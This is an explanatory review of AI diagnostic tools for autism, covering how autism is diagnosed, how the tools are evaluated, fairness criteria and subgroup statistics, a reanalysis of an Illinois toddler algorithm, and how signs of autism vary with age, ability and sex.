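# Bias and generalisation failures in AI diagnostic tools for autism across age, sex, ethnicity and recording setting

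## How is autism diagnosed, and what do AI tools do?

Autism, which diagnostic manuals call autism spectrum disorder, is a neurodevelopmental condition. It affects how a person communicates and relates to others, and it involves repetitive behaviour or unusually narrow interests. US health authorities identified it in about 1 in 36 children in 2020. No laboratory test detects it, so clinicians diagnose it from behaviour, and many places have too few clinicians trained to do so. Researchers and companies have therefore built AI tools that estimate whether a child is autistic from inputs such as questionnaires, videos or voice recordings. Such a tool can be accurate on average and still miss more girls than boys, or be less accurate for one age group, one ethnic group or recordings from one clinic's cameras.

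### The diagnosis

Most of the research uses the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, now in a revised text called DSM-5-TR. Under its criteria, which the US public health agency CDC sets out for clinicians, a child must have lasting difficulty in all three social areas: back-and-forth exchange, such as conversation; nonverbal communication, such as eye contact and gesture; and making and keeping relationships. The child must also show at least two of four kinds of repetitive behaviour: repeated movements or phrases, distress at changes of routine, very intense or narrow interests, and unusually strong or weak reactions to sounds, textures and other sensations. AboutKidsHealth's *Autism spectrum disorder (ASD)*, a guide for families, lists the remaining conditions: the signs must go back to early development, interfere with daily life, and not be better explained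 by another diagnosis.

The two-out-of-four rule allows eleven different combinations of repetitive behaviour, and two autistic children may share none of the four. Severity also varies under the same diagnosis, from children who need very substantial support every day to those whose difficulties only show when school or friendship demands more than they can manage. Autistic traits also vary continuously across the general population. In *Latest clinical frontiers related to autism diagnostic strategies*, Cortese, Bellato and colleagues (2025) describe where to place the clinical threshold as a fundamental but contentious question.

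No blood test or brain scan can diagnose autism. Genes matter a great deal, and *High-precision machine learning identifies a reproducible functional connectivity signature of autism*, a 2025 brain-imaging paper, puts heritability at about 80%. But many different genes contribute, and the same gene can be associated with autism in one person, another condition in a second and no symptoms in a third. According to Cortese and colleagues, a thorough set of genetic tests finds a certain or probable harmful variant in about 24% of autistic people, so a negative result does not rule out autism. Doctors order these tests to look for causes and related medical problems, not to decide whether a child is autistic.

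Other biological markers have not done better. Cortese and colleagues describe an earlier systematic review of 300 studies covering 1,289 biochemical measures. Only 73 had been tested in at least two studies and replicated in more than half of the attempts. None qualified as a diagnostic marker. One common standard requires two independent, well-powered studies in which the marker correctly classifies at least 80% of autistic people and at least 80% of non-autistic people. The same review found 115 brain-imaging studies, 47% of which reported only p values. A p value can show that two groups differ on average, but not how often a scan would classify an individual child correctly. In April 2026, *Serum MAP1A as a Potential Biomarker for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, which proposed a candidate blood marker, noted that the field still had no reliable objective indicator.

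The clinician diagnoses autism from what people report and from observing the child. Parents describe the child's early development, health and family circumstances, and adolescents can also describe their own experience. The clinician observes how the child plays, communicates and behaves with familiar and unfamiliar people, ideally in more than one setting. Hearing, vision, language and general ability also need checking, partly because a child whose social skills are no more delayed than their other abilities does not meet the criteria. Guidelines favour a team of specialists, though recent guidance allows one trained provider to diagnose a straightforward case. The CDC advises clinicians not to base the diagnosis on any single tool.

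Two instruments recur throughout the research on AI tools. In the ADOS-2 (Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, second edition), a trained examiner spends roughly 40 to 60 minutes leading a child through set play and conversation activities that invite social behaviour, and rates what the child does. The ratings add up to a score with a cut-off. In pooled studies of preschoolers that Cortese and colleagues cite, the ADOS-2 identified 94 of every 100 autistic children and wrongly identified 20 of every 100 others as autistic. Clinicians often pair it with the ADI-R, a structured interview with parents, which identified only 52 of every 100 autistic preschoolers. The designers of both meant the scores to inform a clinician's judgement, not replace it.

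The M-CHAT (Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers) is much shorter. A parent answers questions about a toddler's behaviour. It is used for screening, which picks out children who need a full assessment, rather than for diagnosis, which decides whether a child is autistic. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends autism screening for every child at 18 and 24 months, according to the CDC's *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder*. In pooled studies, the M-CHAT flagged 83 of every 100 autistic toddlers and 6 of every 100 who were not autistic.

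A flagged child then has to wait for a full assessment by a qualified professional. An experienced professional can make a reliable diagnosis by age two, according to the CDC, yet the median age at the earliest known diagnosis in the United States is 49 months. Part of that gap arises because some families and doctors notice the signs late, but specialists are also scarce. *A Review of and Roadmap for Data Science and Machine Learning* (Washington and Wall, 2023) cites an estimate that 84% of US counties lack diagnostic and therapeutic resources for autism. That figure doesn't measure waiting times, but *Early Detection Methods for Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Luo, Yin and Dai, 2026) describes months-long waiting lists. Delay matters because support in the first three years may help language and social development most. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the shortage of specialists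 as a reason for authorising the first AI tool for autism diagnosis, as Citeline reported in *First-Of-Its-Kind Autism Software Could Help Diagnose, Treat Children Faster*.

### What the tools take in

Nearly all of these tools are machine-learning models. A developer collects data on children who already have a reference diagnosis, an expert clinical diagnosis treated as the right answer. An algorithm then adjusts the model until its scores separate the autistic children from the rest as well as possible. The finished model scores a new child from the same kind of data. The tools differ mainly in the kind of data they use.

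Answers from parents and clinicians are the input closest to an ordinary assessment. Canvas Dx, from the Californian company Cognoa, combines a parent's questionnaire, a health provider's questionnaire and ratings by trained analysts who watch videos of the child. It returns "positive", "negative" or "indeterminate". The FDA authorised it in June 2021 (Eglovitch, 2021, *FDA authorizes new device to help diagnose pediatric autism*). The FDA's April 2025 clearance documents, reproduced online in Innolitics' *Canvas Dx*, give the permitted age range as 18 to 72 months. That clearance also allows Cognoa to retrain the model and change its thresholds under a plan agreed in advance.

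Gaze tools record where a child looks. One example is EarliPoint, made by the US company EarliTec Diagnostics. The child watches short social videos while an eye tracker follows their gaze, and software turns the pattern of looking into a score. An earlier FDA clearance covered children aged 16 to 30 months. The agency raised the upper limit to 95 months, just under eight years, on 5 March 2026, a date confirmed by its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

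Both products are prescription aids, and US rules require their makers to state on the label that they are not stand-alone diagnostics. Both are authorised for children about whom a parent, caregiver or professional already has a concern, not for screening all toddlers at check-ups.

The remaining kinds of tool are research prototypes as of late 2026, though some are close to the regulator's door:

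- Models that read health records look for telling patterns in the diagnoses, visits and other entries that a child's ordinary medical care leaves behind.
- Video and touch tools measure a child's face, head and body movements on camera, or how the child taps and swipes on a tablet. CAMI-2DNet, which Pappas (2026) describes in *How AI could make autism screening more accessible*, scores how well a child copies simple movements, using ordinary video.
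- Voice models work on the sound of crying, babble or speech, including its pitch and the timing of turns in conversation.
- Image models look for differences in scans of the brain or the eye. One eye-scan prototype began as a 17-year-old's school project, as The Star reported in *A teenager just turned eye scans into an AI test for autism* (2026).

University groups are also starting to work on harder distinctions than the one between autistic and typically developing children. Princeton Engineering's *Digital screening tool distinguishes autism from ADHD* (2026) presents a tool that identifies autism in children who also have attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The company BlinkLab began enrolling children in March 2026 for the main US trial of its smartphone test. It planned to apply to the FDA at the end of the year, according to Small Caps' *BlinkLab commences pivotal FDA 510(k)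 validation program with first participant enrolment*.

Luo and colleagues reviewed 65 sources on early detection and found that more technically sophisticated tools were not reliably better tested. They call the evidence for eye tracking "emerging", that for video movement analysis, voice and brain signals "preliminary", and that for models combining several inputs "exploratory". Brain scanning is also impractical because it is expensive and requires a young child to lie still.

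### Measures of accuracy

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 toddlers attend routine check-ups and 30 of them are autistic, which is close to the US rate. An AI tool gives each child a score from 0 to 100 and flags everyone above 60, a cut-off called the decision threshold. All 1,000 children then have a full expert assessment, so we know which ones are autistic.

| | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
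|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of autistic children whom the tool flags, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-autistic children whom it does not flag, here 873 of 970, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the probability that a flagged child is autistic, which is what that child's parents want to know. Here it is 24 of 121, or 20%. The other 97 flagged children, about four in five, are not autistic. Non-autistic children are so much more numerous that a 10% error rate among them produces far more false positives than true ones.

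Positive predictive value therefore changes with the group tested. If 500 of the 1,000 children were autistic, as might happen in a specialist clinic, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 400 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, raising the value to 89%. EarliPoint's trials produced a positive predictive value of 81%, according to Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment*, which reproduces the FDA's summary. About half of the children in that calculation were autistic. Among the toddlers in the table, the value would be about 12%, even if EarliPoint's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

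Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the developer lowers it from 60 to 50, and the tool flags 27 of the 30 autistic children but also 194 of the others. Sensitivity rises to 90%, but specificity falls to 80% and positive predictive value to 12%. Which setting is better depends on whether missing an autistic child or making a needless referral does more harm, which can't be decided by statistics alone.

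Researchers often use the AUC (area under the curve), a measure that does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random autistic child above a random non-autistic one. The invented group has 30 autistic and 970 non-autistic children, which makes 30 × 970 = 29,100 pairs. If the autistic child has the higher score in about 27,060 of them, the AUC is 0.93. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. Cortese and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 232 AI studies that found pooled AUCs of 0.89 for electrical recordings of brain activity, 0.83 for eye tracking and 0.73 for structural brain scans. Because the AUC measures only ranking, it can be high even when the threshold in use is badly chosen for everyone or for one group of children.

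Sensitivity also depends on how a study counts children who get no definite result. In the trial behind its authorisation, Canvas Dx had a sensitivity of 98%, but only among the 32% of children to whom it gave a positive or negative result. EarliPoint labels a score of 0 or below as consistent with autism, a score above 3 as not consistent, and anything between as borderline. Its sensitivity across all ages is 80% if borderline children are left out and 69% if they are counted as not flagged. Both calculations are valid, since a borderline result is supposed to send the child for more observation, but a comparison between groups of children has to use the same one throughout.

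All of these numbers also depend on which children the developer used for the test. Suppose the 1,000 toddlers attend one hospital's clinics, and the developer trains a model on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200. The test is fair in that the training data included none of those 200, but only about six of them will be autistic, so misclassifying one autistic child changes sensitivity by about 17 percentage points. The 200 also share the hospital's referral habits, equipment and diagnosing clinicians with the 800. External validation means testing the finished model on children from a place or study that supplied none of its training data. Luo and colleagues found that most work on video, voice and brain signals had not included external validation.

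## How can one tell whether a tool works equally well for different children?

To check a tool for bias, evaluators first tabulate its results separately for each subgroup of children who share an age band, sex, ethnicity or other trait. Each table has the same four counts as the toddler example above: autistic children the tool flags (true positives, TP), autistic children it misses (false negatives, FN), non-autistic children it flags (false positives, FP) and non-autistic children it does not flag (true negatives, TN). A fairness criterion requires some quantity computed from these counts to be the same in every subgroup.

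Many of the definitions come from research on criminal courts, where software predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) uses such counts to define the criteria below, though it gives some of them different names.

| Criterion | What must be equal across subgroups |
|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | (TP + TN) / all children |
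| Equalised odds | Sensitivity, TP / (TP + FN), and specificity, TN / (TN + FP) |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) parity | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) parity | TN / (TN + FN) |
| Treatment equality | FP / FN |

Equal accuracy is the easiest measure to understand but the least useful, because a tool can be accurate overall and still miss every autistic child. Among the 1,000 toddlers in the earlier example, a tool that flagged nobody would be right about 970, or 97%. Equalised odds avoids this problem because it compares error rates separately for autistic and non-autistic children. Researchers usually report only the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and specificity, so a reader can't tell from the number alone which gap it is.

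Positive and negative predictive values (PPV and NPV) are calculated among children who received the same result from the tool, rather than among children with the same diagnosis. PPV parity means that a positive result is equally likely to be right for a girl and for a boy, and NPV parity means the same for a negative result. Treatment equality compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. This ratio swings widely when a tool misses only a few children and is undefined when it misses none.

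Some autism studies also report demographic parity, which requires the tool to flag the same share of each subgroup. *Ensemble Modeling of Multiple Physical Indicators to Dynamically Phenotype Autism Spectrum Disorder* uses it to compare age groups and sexes. The measure suits autism badly because clinicians diagnose autism more often in boys than in girls, so a tool that matched their diagnosis for every child would not achieve parity.

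### Why the criteria conflict

Among eight-year-olds in the United States, 49.2 of every 1,000 boys and 14.3 of every 1,000 girls had an autism diagnosis or equivalent record in 2022 (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children*). Suppose that 5% of boys and 1.5% of girls are autistic, and that a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for both.

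| | 10,000 boys | 10,000 girls |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children flagged | 450 of 500 | 135 of 150 |
| Non-autistic children flagged | 950 of 9,500 | 985 of 9,850 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 450 of 1,400, or 32% | 135 of 1,120, or 12% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| False positives per false negative | 19 | 66 |

The tool meets equal accuracy and equalised odds exactly, but it fails treatment equality by a wide margin, and about one in three flagged boys is autistic compared with only one in eight flagged girls. These differences arise only because there are fewer autistic girls than autistic boys, among roughly the same number of non-autistic children of each sex. Prevalence differs less between ethnic groups, so the fairness criteria conflict less there. At the rates that Shaw and colleagues report, the same tool would have a PPV of about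 20% for white children and 26% for Asian and Pacific Islander children.

A better algorithm would not remove the conflict unless it were perfect. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that ties the quantities together. Write p for the prevalence in a subgroup. The true positives make up a share p × sensitivity of all the children, and the false positives make up (1 − p) × the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity. The PPV fixes the ratio between these two shares, and rearranging gives:

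false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but a different p, their false positive rates must differ. To give girls a PPV of 32% while still finding 90% of autistic girls, the tool would have to wrongly flag only 2.9% of non-autistic girls, against 10% of non-autistic boys. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that equal sensitivity and equal PPV can coexist if one accepts unequal false positive rates. But the tool would need to separate autistic from non-autistic girls much better than it separates autistic from non-autistic boys.

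Raising the threshold for girls is easier, but it reduces sensitivity. If the scores of autistic and non-autistic children follow bell curves of equal width, the threshold that raises the girls' PPV to 32% lowers their sensitivity from 90% to about 71%. The tool would then miss 43 of the 150 autistic girls instead of 15.

The conflict disappears only when prevalence is equal or the tool makes no mistakes. Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. People who called the program fair correctly pointed out that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. People who called it biased were also correct that it rated as high-risk 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, against 23% of the white ones.

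Choosing between the criteria therefore means deciding which mistakes matter most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most when a positive result only leads to further checks, as in screening. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. For autism screening, sensitivity seems the natural first thing to compare, because a missed child may lose years of support, while a wrongly flagged child gets an unnecessary assessment. False positives still matter where specialists are scarce, since each one makes other children wait longer. When a tool helps a clinician make the final diagnosis, a false positive does more harm, so PPV deserves more weight.

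All of these criteria assume that the reference diagnosis is correct. If clinicians overlook some autistic girls, a tool that overlooks the same girls will look fair.

### A test on toddlers in Illinois

Kaat, Campagna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions*, applied all five criteria to one autism algorithm. They studied 639 toddlers, on average two and a half years old, who were already receiving early intervention, the state's support for young children with developmental delays. An expert team diagnosed 80.4% of them as autistic. The algorithm combines surveys of the child's caregivers and of the professionals already working with the child, a caregiver interview, and ratings of the child's behaviour during a video call. The experts also used the surveys, interview and video call, which probably increases the algorithm's agreement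 with their diagnoses.

Kaat and colleagues used elastic net regression, which weights each answer or rating and combines the weighted values into a probability of autism. A penalty on large weights pushes the weights of uninformative items to zero. They built the model on 426 children and tested it on the other 213. Rituals and insistence on sameness are part of the diagnostic criteria, but they lowered the predicted chance of autism among these toddlers, so the researchers removed that item.

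The algorithm classifies a child as "likely autistic" above a probability of 0.75 and "likely non-autistic" below 0.50, and children in between need further evaluation. For the fairness analysis, Kaat and colleagues counted a child as flagged only if the result was "likely autistic". In the 213 test children, this gave a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 84% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 97%. The PPV was this high largely because autism was much more common in the sample than in the general population. At the 1-in-31 prevalence among American eight-year-olds in 2022, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 16%.

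The fairness results for the algorithm were as follows, with lower values better:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Equalised odds | PPV parity | NPV parity | Treatment equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys and girls | 0.076 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.155 | 0.438 |
| Black and white | 0.034 | 0.100 | 0.038 | 0.055 | 0.333 |
| Other race and white | 0.143 | 0.177 | 0.046 | 0.180 | 0.333 |
| Hispanic and non-Hispanic | 0.089 | 0.113 | 0.045 | 0.154 | 0.000 |
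| Parents with and without prior concern | 0.022 | 0.164 | 0.009 | 0.129 | 0.233 |
| Cognitive score below 70 and above | 0.176 | 0.200 | 0.146 | 0.205 | 0.500 |

Kaat and colleagues required gaps between groups to be below 0.10 for both accuracy and equalised odds. They concluded that the tool failed on equalised odds for every trait, though the gap between Black and white children was exactly 0.10.

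The two parity columns need care. The paper defines parity as the smaller predictive value divided by the larger, ideally above 0.80, and a value of 0.063 on that definition would be a disaster. The printed figures are evidently plain differences. Working backwards from them and from the group sizes gives these counts:

| | Autistic, flagged | Autistic, missed | Not autistic, flagged | Not autistic, not flagged |
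|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 105 | 16 | 7 | 21 |
| Girls | 46 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Cognitive score 70 or above | 41 | 14 | 7 | 28 |
| Cognitive score below 70 | 110 | 7 | 0 | 6 |

On these counts, the NPV is 57% for boys (21 of 37) and 72% for girls (13 of 18). The difference matches the printed value of 0.155, whereas the ratio would be 0.79. The reconstruction gives an overall sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 83%, slightly below the published figures, but it reproduces every entry in the sex and cognition rows.

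Only 41 of the 213 test children were not autistic. The largest gap between boys and girls was 25 percentage points in specificity, because the tool wrongly flagged seven boys and no girls as autistic. If it had wrongly flagged one girl, the gap would have been 17 points.

Underdiagnosis is measured by sensitivity, the share of autistic children a tool correctly identifies. False positives are non-autistic children, so having fewer of them in a group does not mean that the tool misses more of the group's autistic children. Kaat and colleagues inferred that the algorithm may underdiagnose minoritised groups after finding that false positives were more common among boys, white children, children whose parents already suspected autism and children without cognitive delay. However, the algorithm missed a larger share of autistic boys (16 of 121, or 13%) than of autistic girls (5 of 51, or 10%).

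The cognition results contradict the inference more clearly. The algorithm missed 14 of the 55 autistic children who scored 70 or above (25%), but only 7 of the 117 who scored below 70 (6%). Kaat and colleagues write that children with cognitive delays had more false negatives, apparently inferring this from their lower NPV. That NPV was low because 95% of these children were autistic, so the 7 misses made up about half of the 13 negative results.

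The published gaps for race do not give each group's sensitivity, but the equalised-odds figure means that sensitivity for Black and white children can differ by at most 10 points, in either direction. The paper reports more false negatives among children of other races than among white children. This directly supports the worry about underdiagnosis, but the group is small.

With the lower threshold of 0.50, sensitivity was 98%, so only three or four of the 172 autistic children in the test group fell below it. The algorithm would have sent most of the other children counted as missed for further evaluation. Whether they count as underdiagnosed depends on whether that evaluation takes place.

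Kaat and colleagues also applied the fairness criteria to the interview and the video-call observation separately, using each instrument's usual cut-off. Both failed many of the same tests as the algorithm, and the researchers concluded that the algorithm's biases came from these instruments and it had added none of its own. The equalised-odds gaps only partly support this conclusion. The algorithm had the largest gap for sex (0.250, compared with 0.160 for the observation and 0.017 for the interview) but the smallest for cognitive level. With so few non-autistic children, neither pattern is strong evidence.

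### What small subgroups can show

A 95% confidence interval is a range of true values that fit the data. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In the Illinois test, specificity was 75% for boys (95% confidence interval 57% to 87%) and 100% for girls (77% to 100%). If the seven false positives had fallen at random among the 41 non-autistic children, all seven would have been boys about 5% of the time. This is weak evidence of a sex difference, especially because it is one of 30 comparisons in the table.

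These are Wilson intervals, which *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) also uses for subgroup sensitivity and specificity. The choice of method matters in small groups. If a tool is right about all 13 girls, the usual textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of zero width, even though 13 children are too few to rule out errors. Wilson's method gives a lower limit of n / (n + 3.84) for a perfect result, which here is 13 / 16.84, or 77%.

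Bootstrapping, a popular alternative, has the same problem. It draws new samples at random from the children already in the study, so every new sample of those 13 girls also contains no false positives. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable in extremely small samples. The statistical toolbox *meval* (2025) switches to a special method for the AUC in groups of 50 or fewer.

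A subgroup's total size can also overstate how much evidence it provides. The Illinois test included 64 girls, but only the 13 who were not autistic could be used to measure specificity. Sensitivity depends only on the autistic children, and Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, identify the number of positive cases in the smaller group as the effective sample size. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of an early-warning system outside autism, reports a sensitivity of 67% for a group of 42 people, with an interval from 44% to 88%. Subgroups in autism studies are often about this small. *Ensemble Modeling of Multiple Physical Indicators* reports wide, unstable fairness estimates because it had few girls and few children aged two to four, and it lacked the data to compare locations.

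A large gap in a small group may be due to chance, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that a tool works equally well. The Illinois algorithm identified 90% of autistic girls and 87% of autistic boys, a difference that is far from significant. The confidence interval for that difference runs from 9 points in the boys' favour to 12 points in the girls' favour, so these data can't rule out a 9-point disadvantage for girls.

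A statistical test is much more likely to detect a real gap in a large subgroup than in a small one. In an experiment with non-medical data, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted the same gap of 0.15 in subgroups of different sizes. The test detected it in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling a subgroup "unresolved" when the data cannot confirm a gap, and publishing the smallest gap the study could have detected.

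Comparing an autism screening tool's accuracy across groups requires a large study. Suppose a tool finds 90% of autistic boys and 80% of autistic girls. A study needs roughly 200 autistic children of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. At a prevalence of 14.3 per 1,000, finding 200 autistic girls means fully assessing about 14,000 girls. Studies in specialist clinics need far fewer children, but the children there differ from those at an ordinary check-up.

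Showing that a tool works equally well for two groups requires a different test. Researchers choose in advance the largest gap they would tolerate, say 5 points in either direction, and then check whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. The Illinois interval for the gap between boys and girls extends far beyond it.

Fixed limits such as Kaat and colleagues' 0.10 do not account for sample size. If the algorithm's true specificity were 83% for both sexes, a sample of 28 non-autistic boys and 13 non-autistic girls would still show a gap of more than 10 points about 43% of the time by chance. Testing many subgroups makes such false alarms more likely. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* addresses this with a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. The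 correction also makes real gaps in small groups harder to find.

One gap in the Illinois data is too large to attribute to chance. Sensitivity was 75% (interval 62% to 84%) for autistic children with cognitive scores of 70 or above and 94% (interval 88% to 97%) for those with scores below 70. The published table obscures this difference because its equalised-odds figure for cognition is the larger of the sensitivity and specificity gaps. The specificity gap was slightly larger, at 0.200 compared with 0.195, but it is based on only six non-autistic children with low scores.

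### Equal AUCs with unequal errors

Many autism papers compare subgroups only by AUC. The AUC for girls depends only on how the model ranks girls against each other, so a model can give every girl too low a score without changing that AUC.

Suppose autistic boys score 70 on average and non-autistic boys 45, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. Now subtract 8 points from every girl's score, so that the girls' averages are 62 and 37. The AUC is 0.96 for both sexes. With a threshold of 60 for everyone, the results are very different:

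| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 58% |
| Specificity | 93% | 99% |

Here girls have fewer false positives and more missed diagnoses, the pattern Kaat and colleagues suspected. Their inference would hold for a tool whose scores were shifted like this, but it has to be checked against sensitivity each time, because few false positives can also mean that the tool distinguishes autistic from non-autistic children in that group well.

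*One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) explains the mismatch mathematically. A group's AUC is an average over many thresholds, weighted by where that group's scores lie. Two groups with different scores therefore have AUCs that give more weight to different thresholds, while a clinic applies only one. The paper proposes comparing the groups at the threshold the clinic uses.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 models that detect findings on chest X-rays, using data from two American hospitals that recorded race. No model's AUC differed significantly by race within either hospital. But false positive rates at the shared threshold differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. At the first hospital, the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates in the median model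 was 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the second, it was 6.

Fewer false positives often went with more missed findings. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, Hispanic patients had a lower median false positive rate than white patients (13% versus 28%) but also a lower median sensitivity (50% versus 70%). Using a separate threshold for each group could change such error rates without retraining the model, though Lotfinia and colleagues did not test that.

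Lotfinia and colleagues' AUC result does not prove that the models ranked every group equally well. At the first hospital the median AUC gap was 0.060, but a gap had to reach about 0.082 to count as significant, even before correction for the number of models. They also found that counting images instead of patients badly distorts the tests. When they shuffled race labels among patients, which removed any real difference, they still got a significant gap in false positive rates 52% of the time when counting images, against 5% when counting patients. Autism studies will have the same problem if they collect several video clips or voice recordings from each child and treat them as separate children.

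Pooling data from several places can also create performance gaps between groups. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined data from two hospitals, 40 of the 117 models showed a significant race difference in AUC, although none had shown one within either hospital alone. The racial groups came from the hospitals in different proportions, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.

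## Why do signs of autism differ with age, sex and culture?

A tool identifies autistic children by how they differ from other children. That difference changes as autistic children develop and, less obviously, with the non-autistic children used for comparison. It is ordinary for a baby not to respond to her name at six months, but less so at two years. A way of telling stories that is common in Hong Kong may be unusual in Chicago.

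### The first two years

Babies usually respond to their own names by about five months, according to the review *Prodromal behavioral markers and developmental trajectories of autism spectrum disorder in infancy* (2026). In *Response to Name in Infants Developing Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Miller, Iosif and colleagues (2017) tested 156 infants at up to six visits between 6 and 24 months. An examiner called the infant's name up to four times while the infant played on a parent's lap, and an infant who never turned failed the test.

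Twenty of the infants turned out to be autistic. At six months they failed about as often as the rest, but from nine months they failed more often. The autistic infants' failure rate hardly changed, while the other infants' odds of failing fell by 8 or 9% a month, reaching about a fifth of their six-month level by 24 months. Even in the second year, the sign does not reliably separate the two groups. Six of the 20 autistic children never failed between 12 and 24 months, while about 30% of the others failed at least once.

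A camera can also measure how toddlers turn their heads when called. The review *Digital tools for direct assessment of autism risk during early childhood* (2022) describes a tablet test of 22 autistic and 82 other toddlers. Both groups were equally likely to turn at least once in three calls, but the autistic toddlers turned less often and took longer. Age may also affect how often and how quickly toddlers turn, but this is an inference from Miller and colleagues' results.

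Babbling also changes with age. Yankowitz, Petrulla and colleagues (2022), in *Infants later diagnosed with autism have lower canonical babbling ratios*, measured the share of 267 infants' syllables that were well formed, with a consonant and a full vowel, as in "ba". At six months the share was 2 to 3% in every group. At 12 months it was 16% in infants later diagnosed with autism and 22% in the others. The rise of about 20 percentage points over six months in non-autistic infants was much larger than the 6-point difference between the groups at 12 months. A voice model that ignored a baby's exact age could easily confuse the effects of age and autism, though the study did not test such a model.

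Some early signs separate autistic infants from typically developing ones but not from infants with other delays. By 12 months, infants later diagnosed with autism make less eye contact, smile less at people, and point and gesture less than typical infants, according to the review *Autism Spectrum Disorder Screening Instruments for Very Young Children* (2016). In two studies that compared them with infants who had other developmental disabilities, the groups differed in responding to their names and looking at faces, but not in gesturing. Some autistic children also develop fairly typically in their first year and change in their second, so a test at nine months might find no signs.

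Signs of autism also depend on the activity. *Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children*, a 2024 review, describes infants who looked less at faces when a caregiver interacted with them, but not during singing or play. The choice of video or game can therefore change the difference a gaze tool measures between autistic and non-autistic infants of the same age.

Repetitive behaviour is also hard to interpret this early. The review *Early Warning Signs of Autism* (2026) summarises a study of 12-month-olds in which infants later diagnosed with autism made more repetitive body movements than the others. But repetitive handling of objects was also more common in non-autistic infants who had an autistic sibling.

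### From preschool to adolescence

Many later signs of autism concern conversation, friendship and flexibility. *A cross-cultural study of autistic traits across India, Japan and the UK* (Carruthers, Kinnaird and colleagues, 2018) analysed parents' answers about children aged four to nine on the AQ-Child, a 50-item questionnaire. Some items cover whether a child can follow several people's conversations and notices when a listener is bored. A toddler can do neither, but the same inability in a nine-year-old may be a sign of autism. Carruthers and colleagues add that autistic children without intellectual disability tend to show fewer obvious signs before school age.

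Gaze also changes with age. Conventional analysis had not found a gaze feature shared by autistic children and adults when *Atypical gaze patterns in children and adults with autism spectrum disorders* (Nakano, Tanaka and colleagues, 2010) compared where 104 people looked from moment to moment while watching videos. The comparison was meant to separate the effects of autism from those of development. But the meta-analysis *Eye-Tracking as a Screening Tool in the Early Diagnosis of Autism* (2025) reports reduced looking at faces and other social cues in both infants and older children. The direction of the difference may therefore be fairly stable while the normal amount of looking changes, which would make a single gaze threshold for all ages unreliable.

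Voice pitch falls as children grow, and drops sharply in boys at puberty. A model trained on younger children might mistake the lower pitch of older children for a difference related to autism. This is an inference from how voices normally develop.

### Language and intellectual ability

A child who speaks few words cannot dominate a conversation or take a joke literally, so a clinician has to rely more on gesture, play and movement. A fluent child may do well in a structured task and struggle only with other children. Two autistic children of the same age can therefore show a diagnostic tool very different behaviour.

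Language delay can also look like autism. In Yankowitz and colleagues' study, non-autistic infants who had an autistic sibling and later showed language delay had a babbling ratio of 15% at 12 months, about the same as the autistic infants. They also cite a tablet test of toddlers' speech that separated autistic from typically developing children with an AUC of 0.85. The test's AUC was only 0.57 for separating autism from developmental delay, which is barely better than guessing.

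High ability can instead make autism harder to detect. *Large-scale examination of early-age sex differences in neurotypical toddlers* (Nazari, Ramos Cabo and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm to sort 1,673 autistic and typically developing toddlers by social, language and motor scores, without using their diagnoses. The high-ability cluster contained 96% of the typical toddlers and about 10% of the autistic ones. Those autistic toddlers are presumably the hardest for any tool to find, which fits the Illinois test, where the algorithm missed a larger share of the autistic toddlers with higher cognitive scores.

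### Girls and boys

The largest study of autistic toddlers found very little difference between girls and boys. Nazari and colleagues assessed 339 girls and 1,200 boys in San Diego, at an average age of about two years and five months. They found no significant sex difference on 17 of 18 measures of autistic signs, language, movement and everyday skills. The 131 girls and 397 boys who took an eye-tracking test also spent similar shares of their time looking at social rather than geometric images.

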